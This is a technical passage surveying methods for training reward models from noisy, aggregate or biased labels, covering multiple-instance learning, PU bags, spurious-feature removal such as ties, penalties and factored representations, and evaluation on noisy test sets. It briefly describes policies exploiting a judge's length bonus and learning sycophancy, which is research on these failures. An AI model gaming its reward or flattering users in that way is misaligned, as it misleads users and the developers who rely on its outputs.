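In control tasks, the label on the whole is often a number. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treats a trajectory as a bag whose label is its return, the sum of the rewards at each moment. The sum replaces the maximum used in the standard assumption.

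They also drop the usual assumption that the reward depends only on the current state and action. A chat offers a simple example: asking for a booking number is reasonable the first time and annoying the third time, though the words are the same. In their model, a hidden state h carries the relevant history forward, and the return is

G = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), with h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t),

where s is the visible state and a the action. The reward function R, the update rule δ and the initial hidden state all have to be learned from the returns, by minimising the squared error of the predicted return.

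The researchers used LSTMs, networks that carry a memory from one time step to the next. One version predicts the return from the final memory and computes each reward as the difference between successive predictions. Another predicts a reward at every step and adds up the rewards. A third does the same but also feeds the current state and action directly to the output layer, so the memory only has to store the history.

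In the Key task, an agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key from another zone. The visible state is the agent's position, which doesn't show whether it has the key. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Model | Error in return | Error in reward |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, return from final memory | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, sum of rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
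| LSTM, sum of rewards with direct input | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The second model predicted the return best but was almost as bad at predicting individual rewards as the model without memory. Accuracy on wholes is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on parts, as with max pooling. The last model was the best on average across the five tasks, and agents trained with its rewards and memory performed closest to agents trained with the true rewards and hidden state. They outperformed those agents on two tasks, including one where a lunar lander had to take off again after 50 time steps on the pad. Early and colleagues think the learned memory was easier for the agent to use than the true hidden state.

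To test the effect of wrong labels, they swapped returns between randomly chosen trajectories in up to half of the dataset, which kept the overall distribution of labels the same. In nearly every case on the four smaller tasks, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the best model did as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect labels.

Random swaps are fairly harmless in principle, because they shrink the predictions towards the average but keep their order. If a share q of the trajectories get a label drawn at random from the dataset, the expected label is (1 − q) times the true return plus q times the average return. With q = 0.3 and an average of 10, a trajectory worth 50 has an expected label of 38. All the labels came from programmed rewards, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with human judgement. A person who gives too much weight to the end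 of a trajectory makes an error that depends on history, and a model with memory could learn that error as part of the reward.

### Bags of unsafe trajectories

Sometimes a developer has a few recordings of unsafe behaviour and many unlabelled ones. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) use such data to learn a cost, which works as a reward with the opposite sign. Each bag holds K whole trajectories, all from either the unsafe set or the unlabelled set, which contains both safe and unsafe trajectories.

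If a share s of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, a bag of K unlabelled trajectories contains at least one safe trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − s)^K. With s = 0.2, this probability is 20% for K = 1, 83% for K = 8 and 97% for K = 16. A network gives each state and action a cost between 0 and 1. The score of a bag is the average total cost of its trajectories, with later costs discounted. A Bradley-Terry loss trains the network to score the unsafe bag higher.

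Burnwal and colleagues prove that the unsafe bag really has the higher cost with the same probability, assuming that all unsafe trajectories cost about the same. If their costs vary, one safe trajectory in a bag of 64 barely changes the average. Larger bags still help, because an average over more trajectories varies less by chance, which makes the true difference between the two sets easier to see. Bags thus reduce label noise. The assumption that costs add up, which Christiano and colleagues made for their clips, links the label to single moments.

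The policy then learns to imitate the unlabelled trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high estimated cost. The experiments used 50 unsafe and 200 unlabelled trajectories per task. On three tasks with a speed limit, SafeMIL was safer than all the baselines without losing reward. It was also safer on one of three navigation tasks and competitive on the other two, though a method that compares single trajectories was safer on one of those two. In a test on one speed task with bags of 1 to 128 trajectories, safety improved with bag size and then levelled off.

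One of the baselines applied the PU risk to single state-action pairs, with the unsafe data as the labelled class. It treated every moment of an unsafe trajectory as a known example of risky behaviour, although a car that ran a red light may have driven safely for the rest of the trip. This may be one reason it did worse than SafeMIL on the speed tasks.

### Bags that are only positive or unlabelled

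The 2018 survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* lists multi-instance learning among the fields related to PU learning. Under the standard assumption, every instance in a negative bag is a known negative, while the instances in a positive bag are unlabelled. Jia, Guo and colleagues used this relation, with positive and negative swapped, in the customer-service study described in the first section. The rail company could do the same with copied answers if it assumes that every part of a copied answer is good.

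Complaints are harder to use. A complaint suggests that at least one reply in the conversation was bad, but doesn't show which one. Silence may mean that all the replies were good or that the customer didn't bother to complain. The company has positive bags (conversations with complaints) and unlabelled bags (conversations without them), but no reply with a known label.

*Convex Formulation of Multiple Instance Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Bags* (Bao, Sakai and colleagues, 2017) describes two approaches. The first applies the PU risk to whole bags, which are conversations here. Its class prior is the share of all conversations that contain a bad reply. It produces a classifier for conversations that doesn't score individual replies.

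The second approach compares the instances in the two sets of bags. Let θ be the share of bad replies in conversations that contain at least one, and π the share of such conversations among all conversations. Bad replies then make up θ of the replies in the complaint set and πθ of those in the unlabelled set. For any type of reply, its frequency in the complaint set minus its frequency in the unlabelled set equals

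θ(1 − π) × (its frequency among bad replies − its frequency among good replies).

Suppose θ = 0.3 and π = 0.2, and replies that state a deadline without checking the policy make up 12% of bad replies and 4% of good ones. They make up 6.4% of the replies in the complaint set and 4.5% of those in the unlabelled set. This difference of 1.9 points is the 8-point gap between bad and good replies multiplied by θ(1 − π), which is 0.24. Since θ(1 − π) is always positive, a type of reply that is more common in the complaint set is more typical of bad replies. Given enough data, a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart would therefore rank replies correctly without an estimate of θ or π.

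The derivation assumes that customers are equally likely to complain about every kind of bad reply. If they complain about rudeness but rarely notice a wrong deadline, the classifier mainly learns to detect rudeness. The derivation also assumes that the replies in a bag are independent draws. This is roughly plausible for replies on separate matters but false for prefixes of the same solution, because each prefix contains the shorter ones.

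Nobody seems to have published a language-model reward model trained on positive and unlabelled bags. SafeMIL comes closest, since its bags are either known to be unsafe or unlabelled, but each label applies to a whole trajectory and its loss doesn't use a class prior. A more direct combination would pool the error probabilities of the replies, as LCA does for prefixes, and use the pooled value in the PU risk for whole conversations. The developer would have to choose a temperature and a class prior, and would need some conversations with labelled replies to check both choices.

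## Keeping spurious features out of the learned reward

Some label sources are consistently biased, such as customers who complain about rudeness but not about wrong deadlines, or an AI judge that favours long answers. Corrections designed for randomly flipped labels do not remove these systematic errors.

### What a consistent bias does to the fit

Suppose an AI judge scores each answer at its true quality q plus a bonus b for every word. If it then chooses between A and B according to the Bradley-Terry model, it prefers A with probability

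σ(q(A) − q(B) + b · (length(A) − length(B))).

A reward model minimizes its loss on these labels when its margin equals the expression inside σ. With unlimited data, it therefore learns q + b · length, plus a constant that can differ between questions.

Suppose the correct refund answer, A, has 40 words and a true margin of 2.20 over B, which has 120 words and the wrong deadline. If the judge adds 0.04 per word, B gains 3.20 from its extra 80 words, and A's margin falls to −1.00. The judge then picks B 73% of the time. The table shows the margin a reward model would learn with several of the losses described earlier, each set for a noise rate of 0.2.

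| Loss | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|
| (True margin) | 2.20 |
| Ordinary | −1.00 |
| Label smoothing | −0.57 |
| Forward or backward correction | −2.04 |
| Sigmoid | Negative, and growing with training |

Forward and backward correction make the error worse because they treat most of the 27% of votes for A as accidental flips, which widens B's lead. A small-loss filter would also keep the labels that favour B, because their loss is only 0.31.

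A developer cannot detect the judge's length bias from how well the reward model fits the labels. The model's probabilities match the judge's choices on both old and new pairs, and more labels only make its estimate of b more precise. A judge with no length bias would produce the same labels if each extra word really were worth 0.04, so the labels alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The developer can distinguish them by adding 80 words of filler to A and having the judge compare the two versions. If the judge prefers the padded version 96% of the time, it is rewarding length itself.

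The policy then exploits the bonus. Adding 55 words of filler raises the reward by 2.20, as much as the quality difference between the two refund answers.

### Features that accompany quality in correct labels

A reward model can learn to reward length even when every label is correct, if longer answers are better on average and its estimate of content quality is imperfect.

Let q be the difference in quality between two answers, with a variance of 1 across pairs. The model has two clues to it: its reading of the content, c, and the difference in length, l. Both are scaled so that they equal q plus an independent random error, with variances v_c and v_l. If everything is normally distributed, the best estimate of q is

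(c/v_c + l/v_l) / (1 + 1/v_c + 1/v_l).

When v_l = 1 and the model reads the content fairly accurately (v_c = 0.25), content gets four times the weight of length. On a subject where the model reads the content poorly (v_c = 4), the ratio is reversed. Length loses its influence only as v_c approaches zero.

Using length in this way is correct for the training data, but it fails when optimizing the reward leads a policy to write longer answers, because length then no longer accompanies quality. Tien and colleagues studied this problem in preference-based reward learning in 2022 and called it causal confusion. Sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, can arise in either way. A judge may favour agreeable answers, or agreeable answers may be preferred for their accuracy because users are often right.

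According to *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), DPO learns to rely on a spurious feature when either the winners have more of the feature than the losers on average, or differences in the feature correlate with differences in quality. Both conditions depend on the data source, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't change them.

Relying on spurious features can greatly reduce a reward model's accuracy when those features stop matching quality. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned to choose the better of two invented hotels. Quality depended on price, distance, star rating and a random term left out of the description. Seven other fields, such as lobby size and building age, had no effect on quality but matched it in 85% of the hotels. The trained model ordered 97.8% of new pairs correctly when these fields still matched quality,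 73.4% when they were unrelated to it, and 30.5% when the better hotels had the worse-looking values in these fields. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained once, scored 12.7% on the last test.

### Adding pairs that separate quality from everything else

One remedy is to add training pairs in which the spurious feature is no longer correlated with quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and then produces two kinds of pairs. Crome doesn't require a list of spurious features.

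In a causal pair, the language model rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse while changing as little else as possible. For the rail company, it might change only the deadline in the correct refund answer, which makes the original the preferred answer.

A neutral pair consists of two existing answers attached to an unrelated question. Both refund answers are useless to someone asking about lost luggage, so the label is a tie. The loss for a tie with margin m is

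−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest at m = 0. At a margin of 2.20 it is 1.21 instead of 0.69, and its slope pushes the margin towards zero with a strength of 0.40. If the reward model still prefers the longer answer when neither is relevant, this loss reduces the preference.

Before training, Crome keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. Srivastava and colleagues trained the reward models on UltraFeedback and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate the new pairs. They compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that takes two answers from other questions and labels them as a tie. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two answers directly, average accuracy on a standard benchmark was 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome.

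The evidence that Crome removes spurious features is weaker than these figures suggest. When the benchmark was changed in ways that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But the changes lowered Crome's accuracy by a relative 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%, so most of Crome's lead on the changed benchmark comes from being more accurate in general. Gains were largest on safety questions, where pairs that differ in one important respect probably teach the model a good deal about content.

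Every version of Crome with neutral pairs outperformed a version with causal pairs alone. The unrelated-question version was best on the original benchmark. On the altered one, the best version rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style, then labelled the two as a tie. This tests style more directly, but the rewritten content never matches perfectly. The unrelated-question method avoids rewriting, but a network could learn to give equal scores to irrelevant answers and still reward length in relevant ones.

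Crome uses a language model to list the attributes that count as quality, and treats everything else as spurious. This covers features that nobody thought of, but it also means that any real aspect of quality missing from the list is treated as spurious.

### Choosing the ties with the most effect

Moya and colleagues start from a feature the developer has already identified. A program takes the winning answer from a preference pair and changes only that feature, for instance by deleting all the emojis. The original and the altered copy are treated as a tie, and one of them is recorded as the winner at random. The two answers have the same content and both are relevant, unlike a pair attached to an unrelated question.

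Training on a tie changes the model only if the model scores the two answers differently. If d is the difference in the spurious features and m the margin, the gradient is

(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d,

where β is the DPO constant. At a margin of zero the tie has no effect, and at large margins its effect levels off.

The method ranks ties by how much they reduce the model's total reliance on the spurious features. It measures this reliance by the spurious energy, which is the average squared contribution of those features to the margin. A tie's influence is the rate at which this energy falls when the tie receives a small weight in training. The method calculates the influence from three quantities: the gradient above, the direction in which the energy falls fastest, and the curvature of the DPO loss, which determines how far the model moves in response to the added weight.

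That calculation takes a lot of computation for a language model, so Moya and colleagues also derive a shortcut. If the feature differences in the ties are normally distributed with the same pattern as in the preference data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), where m is the tie's margin under the trained model. A tie with a margin of 2 then has more than twelve times the expected influence of a tie with a margin of 0.5 (1.52 versus 0.12). The developer can therefore score all the ties with the trained model and keep those with the largest margins in either direction.

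The table shows results for the hotel task, where the model trained on 5,000 ordinary comparisons plus the selected ties. In each tie, the program replaced the seven irrelevant fields with those of another hotel.

| Ties added | Accuracy, fields unrelated to quality | Accuracy, fields reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 30.5% |
| 500 at random | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.9% | 92.1% |
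| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 95.3% |

In another task, the safe answer to a harmful request was always the better one and usually also had more blue-diamond emojis. When the emoji pattern was reversed, accuracy was 59.3% with 500 random ties, 68.4% with the 500 largest-margin ties and 75.5% with all 2,000. Selection makes a small number of ties more effective, but using all of them worked best in both tasks. The model can only score ties that have already been written, so selection saves training time but not the work of writing them. It could also reduce checking if people reviewed only the selected ties.

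Adding all the ties lowered accuracy on pairs with the original emoji pattern from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the model no longer used a feature that predicted the label there. It is also better to retrain from the start than to continue from a trained model. When Moya and colleagues continued training the hotel model, accuracy on the unrelated-fields test rose to 86.9%, but the model's sensitivity to the irrelevant fields did not fall. Their measure of sensitivity, the average squared margin on held-out ties, was 27.4 before training on the ties, 32.8 after continued training on all of them and 0.5 after fresh training.

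These experiments used correct labels. If a biased judge's labels stay in the data, ties reduce the learned bias but do not eliminate it, because those labels still favor the spurious feature. For example, when two equally good answers differ by 80 words, the judge from the earlier example prefers the longer one 96% of the time. If the developer adds an equal number of ties with the same length difference, the longer answer wins 73% of the combined comparisons, and the learned bonus falls from 0.04 to about 0.012 per word. With three ties per judged pair, it falls to about 0.006.

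### Penalising dependence on a named feature

A developer can also change the objective instead of the data. Early methods did this for length only. ODIN, from 2024, gives the reward model two output layers, one for quality and one for length, and uses only the quality score to train the policy.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a penalty that works for any feature the developer can measure. The goal is counterfactual invariance, which means that a response would keep its score if only the feature changed. Checking this directly would require an altered copy of each response. They settle for a weaker condition, that scores be statistically independent of the feature. The method sorts responses into bins, for example by length, and minimises

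average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m and the sum covers all pairs of bins. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between the averages of any one function over the two distributions, with the function limited to a smooth class. It is zero if the distributions are identical. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

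A conditional version applies the penalty separately to the chosen and the rejected responses. Wang and colleagues compared the two versions in a test of sycophancy. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with 80% probability and otherwise to the rejected one, then trained a policy against each reward model. The table gives the share of test questions on which all 50 of the policy's sampled responses contained the phrase.

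| Reward model | Questions with the phrase in every response |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.6% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8% |

The conditional penalty probably did better because whether a response contained the phrase depended only on its label, so among the chosen responses the phrase was unrelated to content. A reward based purely on correctness therefore satisfies the conditional penalty but violates the unconditional one, since responses with the phrase were more often correct.

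The reverse is true when the judge favours length. Suppose length is unrelated to quality before anyone labels the pairs. Among the responses the judge chooses, the longer ones are then worse on average, because their length helped them win. A reward that matched true quality would therefore violate the conditional penalty. Enforcing that penalty leaves part of the length bonus in place, so the unconditional version is the right one here. To choose between the two, the developer needs to know how the feature became correlated with the label.

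Choosing the wrong penalty can lower accuracy. In review-classification experiments, Wang and colleagues filtered the data so that positive reviews always mentioned a particular concept, such as food. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty removed almost all of the bias and raised accuracy from about 70% to 98%. On film reviews, it reduced the bias but lowered average accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the unconditional penalty left more of the bias but raised average accuracy to 88%. They leave the reason for this trade-off to future work.

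The developer has to name the feature, measure it and decide that it is spurious. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "true" causality in their method means what the user believes to be true.

### Separating the representation into two parts

If a reward model internally represented an answer's quality separately from everything else about the answer, the developer could base the score on the quality part alone. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to learn this separation without specifying any spurious features.

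Their method, CausalRM, maps the representation h to a "causal" part z_c and a "non-causal" part z_n. It combines five terms, each with its own weight:

- the ordinary preference loss, with the score computed from z_c alone;
- a penalty on the amount of information in z_c, which discourages it from keeping details that don't help to predict the label;
- the error in reconstructing h from both parts, so that what z_c leaves out has to go into z_n;
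- a similar information penalty on z_n;
- an adversarial term. A second network tries to predict the label from z_n, and training changes z_n to make that prediction fail.

Nobody specifies in advance which features are spurious, so the method in effect infers this from the labels. This is a serious weakness if the judge is biased. If the judge favours long answers, length helps to predict its labels, so the adversarial term pushes length out of z_n and the preference loss pulls it into z_c, where it would be treated as causal.

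The results are better than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen and 20% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF, then tested on pairs where each response had a 30% chance of containing the phrase. Compared with training on unaltered data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. Yet when only one response in a training pair had the phrase, that response was the chosen one 94% of the time, so the objective strongly favored using it. The penalty on information may have prevented this, since InfoRM, an earlier method with that penalty but no non-causal part, lost only 4.0 points.

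CausalRM's scores also varied little with the length of mathematical solutions, whereas other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores. This is weaker evidence because the solutions answered different problems, so their scores may not be comparable. Longer solutions may also belong to harder problems, where lower confidence is reasonable.

The trained policies provide stronger evidence. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 74.0% of test problems correctly when trained against CausalRM, compared with 67.8% when trained against an ordinary reward model and 72.5% with the best alternative.

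### When the right part can be identified

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) ask when data can determine the non-spurious part. They assume that hidden variables generate each question and answer, and that the text determines those variables.

The first theorem assumes that the developer can measure a surrogate S for the spurious feature, such as length. The non-spurious variables are those independent of S. The theorem also assumes that S affects the remaining variables strongly enough that any event that depends on them has different probabilities for at least two values of S. A model that reproduces the joint distribution of texts and S can then recover the non-spurious variables, up to a transformation that loses no information.

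The second theorem needs several labellers instead of a surrogate, each of whom bases rewards on some subset of the hidden variables. If the labellers vary enough, the data are sufficient to identify the variables they all use. These are the non-spurious ones if every labeller accounts for all of the true quality and no spurious feature influences every labeller. Ng and colleagues point out that a spurious feature used by every labeller would be indistinguishable from a real one.

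That condition rules out a single AI judge, since with only one judge every feature it uses counts as shared. It also rules out a panel of judges that all favour length. In principle, one judge without the bias would be enough to expose it, which is a reason to choose judges with different preferences over judges with similarly high accuracy. But the theorem also assumes rewards are linear in the hidden variables, and Ng and colleagues tested only the case with a known surrogate.

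Researchers trained an encoder to split text into spurious and non-spurious parts, and a reward model on the non-spurious part. They then varied how often the spurious feature matched the label and recorded the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Sycophancy | Concepts in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Penalty of Wang and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |
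| Non-spurious part only | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The method was the most robust, but its accuracy was only 11 to 14 points above random scores. The separation was also incomplete, since a reward model trained on the supposedly spurious part still reached 0.53 on the reviews. Ng and colleagues used small, old language models (BERT and GPT-2), so a stronger encoder might do better.

### Giving more weight to pairs that a shortcut gets wrong

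Sometimes a developer can't name the spurious feature but knows that one part of the input is not enough to judge the answer. For example, a reward model that judges answers to questions about images should need the image. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that such models often hardly use it.

Li and colleagues trained reward models on each of three datasets of image questions. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new pairs from the dataset used for training and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Text-only models scored only 1.2 points lower on the first of these tests. In one dataset, the rejected answers were good answers with invented details added, and a text-only model identified them 99.5% of the time. Length explained little of the text-only models' accuracy, which fell only slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers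 in the test sets.

On average, the ordinary models were also 39.5 points less accurate on pairs from other datasets that the text-only model got wrong. Part of that gap would exist anyway, since such pairs are probably harder or more often mislabelled.

One remedy is to train a text-only model alongside the full one and give more weight to pairs that the text-only model gets wrong. This raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. The developer only has to decide that text alone is insufficient, because the text-only model finds the particular shortcuts.

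The same idea could apply to length. In the earlier filtering example, a judge picked the longer answer in 840 of 1,000 pairs, and 240 of those labels were wrong. A model given only length assigns the judge's choice a probability of 0.84 in those pairs and 0.16 in the other 160. As a simple illustration, suppose each pair is weighted by 1 minus this probability. The 840 pairs then have a total weight of 134, and so do the 160, so length no longer predicts the winner. The wrong labels' share of the weight falls from 24% to 14%.

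Reweighting does harm when the label errors are random. If a simple rule is correct for all 1,000 pairs but 50 labels are flipped by accident, the same weighting gives those 50 wrong labels half of the total weight. A developer should therefore reweight only when the main problem is a shortcut, or after cleaning up the random errors another way.

### When length or agreement is part of quality

All these methods require deciding which features are spurious, and few features are spurious everywhere. Length is sometimes necessary, since explaining how to claim compensation takes more words than giving the opening hours. Agreeing with the user is part of a good answer when the user is right.

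Penalizing the reward's dependence on length ignores real differences in quality between long and short answers. Suppose long answers to the rail company's questions have an average quality of 2 and short ones an average of 1, because the long ones more often include the steps a customer needs. If the scores must have the same average in both groups, the simplest adjustment subtracts 1 from the score of every long answer. A complete answer with a quality of 2.3 then scores 1.3 and ranks below a short one with a quality of 1.6. Subtracting an estimated length bonus has the same problem. If the judge adds 0.04 per word and real quality rises by 0.01 per word, a regression of reward on length gives a slope of 0.05, and subtracting 0.05 per word also removes the increase due to quality.

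Ties handle the objection better because they hold the content fixed. A tie between an answer and the same answer with filler trains the model to give no credit for filler, while a longer answer can still earn credit for the steps it includes. This works only if the change doesn't affect quality. Deleting emojis from a safety warning doesn't, but shortening an explanation might. Even in the hotel task, the building's age and year of renovation were irrelevant only because the researchers had defined quality that way, and real guests might well care about both.

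When the spurious feature is agreement with the user, the developer needs examples where the user is wrong. In the sycophancy experiment of Wang and colleagues, every user suggested the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was always true. Their result therefore shows that the penalty suppresses a phrase, but not that it makes a policy more truthful.

Developers sometimes want the reward to be independent of a feature whatever the labels indicate. For example, a company may decide that a customer's race must not affect the score even if it predicts the judge's preference. Wang and colleagues also applied their penalty to demographic groups mentioned in conversations, and their average measure of discrimination in the policy's decisions fell from 0.121 to 0.058.

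### When the writer of the pairs shares the judge's bias

Crome depends on a language model to write pairs of answers that differ only in quality. If that model has the same biases as the judge, the new pairs can strengthen those biases instead of removing them. For example, the model may add headings and a friendly opening when asked to make an answer about refunds clearer, or delete a sentence when asked to make one less accurate. Both edits make the better answer in the pair the longer one.

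Crome partly guards against this by attaching its own causal pairs to unrelated questions and labelling them as ties, which discourages the reward model from rewarding the added length itself. This does not help if the bias is already in the list of quality attributes. If the model that writes the pairs lists warmth or thoroughness as essential, its pairs will reward those traits, and the developer will see nothing unusual in the training loss.

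Srivastava and colleagues repeated their main experiment using a weaker model, the open-weight Gemma-3-27B, to write the new pairs. Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. They conclude that the method doesn't just pass on the writer's knowledge, though about half of the gain seems to have depended on the stronger writer. The experiment provides little evidence about bias shared by the judge and the writer, because GPT-4 had rated the original data and Google's models wrote the new pairs. Shared bias is a greater risk for a developer who uses one model as both judge and writer.

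The rail company can check the pairs directly for features that a program can measure. For example, it can reject any pair whose better and worse versions differ in length by more than a few words. It can also write some pairs without a language model. Changing "28 days" to "60 days" in a correct answer, for instance, makes it wrong without changing its length, tone or layout.

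## Testing a reward model trained on noisy labels

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs held back from its training data. Those pairs contain the same kinds of wrong labels, so a good model can score too low or a bad one too high.

### Accuracy on noisy test labels

Suppose a share ε of the test labels is wrong, whatever the pair contains. A reward model with true accuracy a matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

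a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

When 25% of the test labels are wrong (ε = 0.25), a model that orders 90% of pairs correctly scores 70%, and a perfect model scores 75%. The noise also shrinks differences between models, so an improvement from 90% to 94% in true accuracy raises the score by only two points.

A developer who knows ε can recover the true accuracy as (score − ε)/(1 − 2ε), but a small error in ε can shift the result by several percentage points. A score of 70% corresponds to 90% accuracy if ε is 0.25, 83% if it is 0.20, and 95% if it is 0.28. Even with the right ε, the developer needs about nine times as many noisy pairs as clean ones to measure an accuracy of 90% with the same precision.

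Systematic errors are worse because they can reverse the ranking of two models. In the earlier filtering example, the judge picked the longer answer in 840 of 1,000 pairs and was wrong in 240 of them. A model that always picks the longer answer matches 84% of the judge's labels but is right only 60% of the time, while a perfect model matches 76%. Putting the length rule's score into the formula with ε = 0.24 gives an impossible accuracy of 115%, which shows that the errors are not uniform. A model with a milder length bias would get a plausible figure, so the developer would not notice the bias.

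### What 500 clean pairs can show

The rail company could ask staff who know the refund rules to check 500 pairs. If the reward model gets 450 right, its accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.3 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to 93%. That is precise enough to expose the length rule, but not to distinguish 90% accuracy from 91%.

Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise than testing them on different pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the measured difference in accuracy. Suppose both models are tested on the same 500 pairs, and only model A is right on 30 of them and only model B on 15. A's accuracy is 3 points higher, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 5.6 points. If the company had tested each model on a different set of 500 pairs and found the same accuracies, 91% and 88%, the interval would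 run from −0.8 to 6.8 points.

A random sample covers rare questions poorly. If 30 of 10,000 pairs concern season tickets, 500 random pairs will contain one or two of them. The company should therefore choose some pairs deliberately. For example, it could choose them so that the shorter answer is better in half the test pairs, in which case the length rule scores 50%.

The checking also has to be careful. In the Skywork experiments described earlier, checking barely helped when people only read the two responses, but it helped a good deal when they had search and other tools.

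A developer has to divide clean labels between training and testing, because labels used for training cannot also be used for testing. In the CleanRM experiments on UltraFeedback, Pan and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off once they used about 60% of their clean labels. A developer in that position could keep the rest for testing with little loss of accuracy.

### Simulated and natural noise

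Most papers on noisy preferences take a public dataset, treat its labels as true and flip some of them. This provides a clean test set, but the flips often favor the method being tested. The FA-DPO experiments generated flips with the same kind of logistic model that FA-DPO fits, and ImplicitRM's simulated users copied every good answer with equal probability. The CleanRM experiments based the flip rates on a reward model's predictions, and CleanRM estimates those rates with a similar small network.

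Pan and colleagues motivate SelectiveRM with Cleanlab's high noise estimates for HH-RLHF and SHP, then test it on the three datasets with the fewest flagged labels, because those labels can stand in for the truth. This is sensible for a controlled experiment, but it leaves out the datasets that seem to need the method most. On UltraFeedback, the test treats GPT-4's ratings as the true labels, so a reward model scores better for reproducing GPT-4's biases.

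The SelectiveRM and CleanRM papers have ten methods in common, counting training without correction. The table shows R² on HelpSteer for seven of them.

| Method | Flips unrelated to content | Flips that depend on content |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | −0.187 |
| Forward correction | 0.116 | −0.100 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.006 |
| HOC | 0.138 | 0.047 |
| CSGN | 0.222 | 0.215 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.259 |
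| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.286 |

All ten methods finish in the same order on UltraFeedback, and in nearly the same order on the other two datasets. This is encouraging for a developer who doesn't know what kind of noise the labels contain. Forward correction's second-to-last place is a little odd, because the method assumes error rates that depend only on the true label, which is how the first experiment flipped the labels. The methods may differ mainly in how well they stop a network from memorising labels, and less in how well they model the noise. Both papers come from largely the same group and train a small network on top of the same frozen language model. Neither tests errors that depend on a feature such as length.

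Independent groups rarely retest these methods, and their results can differ greatly from the original ones, as they did for SCAN and robust DPO. Some methods, such as FA-DPO, also look less effective when tested without added label flips.

Mathematics allows a better test of natural noise, because a program can check the answers that a reward model has scored. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, tested existing reward models this way, treating any score above zero as a prediction that the answer was correct.

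| Reward model | Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | School mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | School mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 53% | 23.1% |

Real error rates can thus be high and very lopsided, whereas many simulations flip both kinds of label equally often. The measured rates are only approximate, because the researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting right ones, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to recognise.

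### Benchmarks and what they predict

Public benchmarks have cleaner labels than a typical training set. To control for style, RM-Bench includes a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting of each right and wrong answer. Its hardest comparisons pair a right answer with a more elaborate wrong one, so a reward model that rates elaborate answers higher gets fewer than half of them right.

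RewardBench 2, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, gives the reward model one correct and three incorrect responses to most prompts, so guessing scores 25%. Most of the prompts are new and come from real users, which reduces the chance that a model has trained on them. A separate part contains questions with several correct answers and tests whether the reward model scores the correct answers close together and above the wrong ones. RewardBench 2 reports that benchmark scores predicted performance well in best-of-N selection but less reliably in reinforcement learning, particularly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

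In the CleanRM experiments, a reward model's accuracy did predict how safe the policy trained against it would be. Pan and colleagues trained two policies against each of six reward models and tested them on three sets of harmful requests. In all six tests, ranking the reward models by their policies' safety scores gave the same order as ranking them by R² on clean labels. The reward models were all trained on the same data, though, and differed mainly in how they handled noise.

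By contrast, results in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* show that a large gain in locating errors barely improved the choice of answers. Ten reward models each chose among eight solutions to mathematics problems. Their average accuracy ranged only from 60.0% to 60.8%, while a perfect selector would have reached 69.1%. The Qwen team's released model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, which tests how well models locate errors, and reached 60.6% accuracy in choosing answers. The paper's own model averages about 48 on ProcessBench and reached 60.1%.

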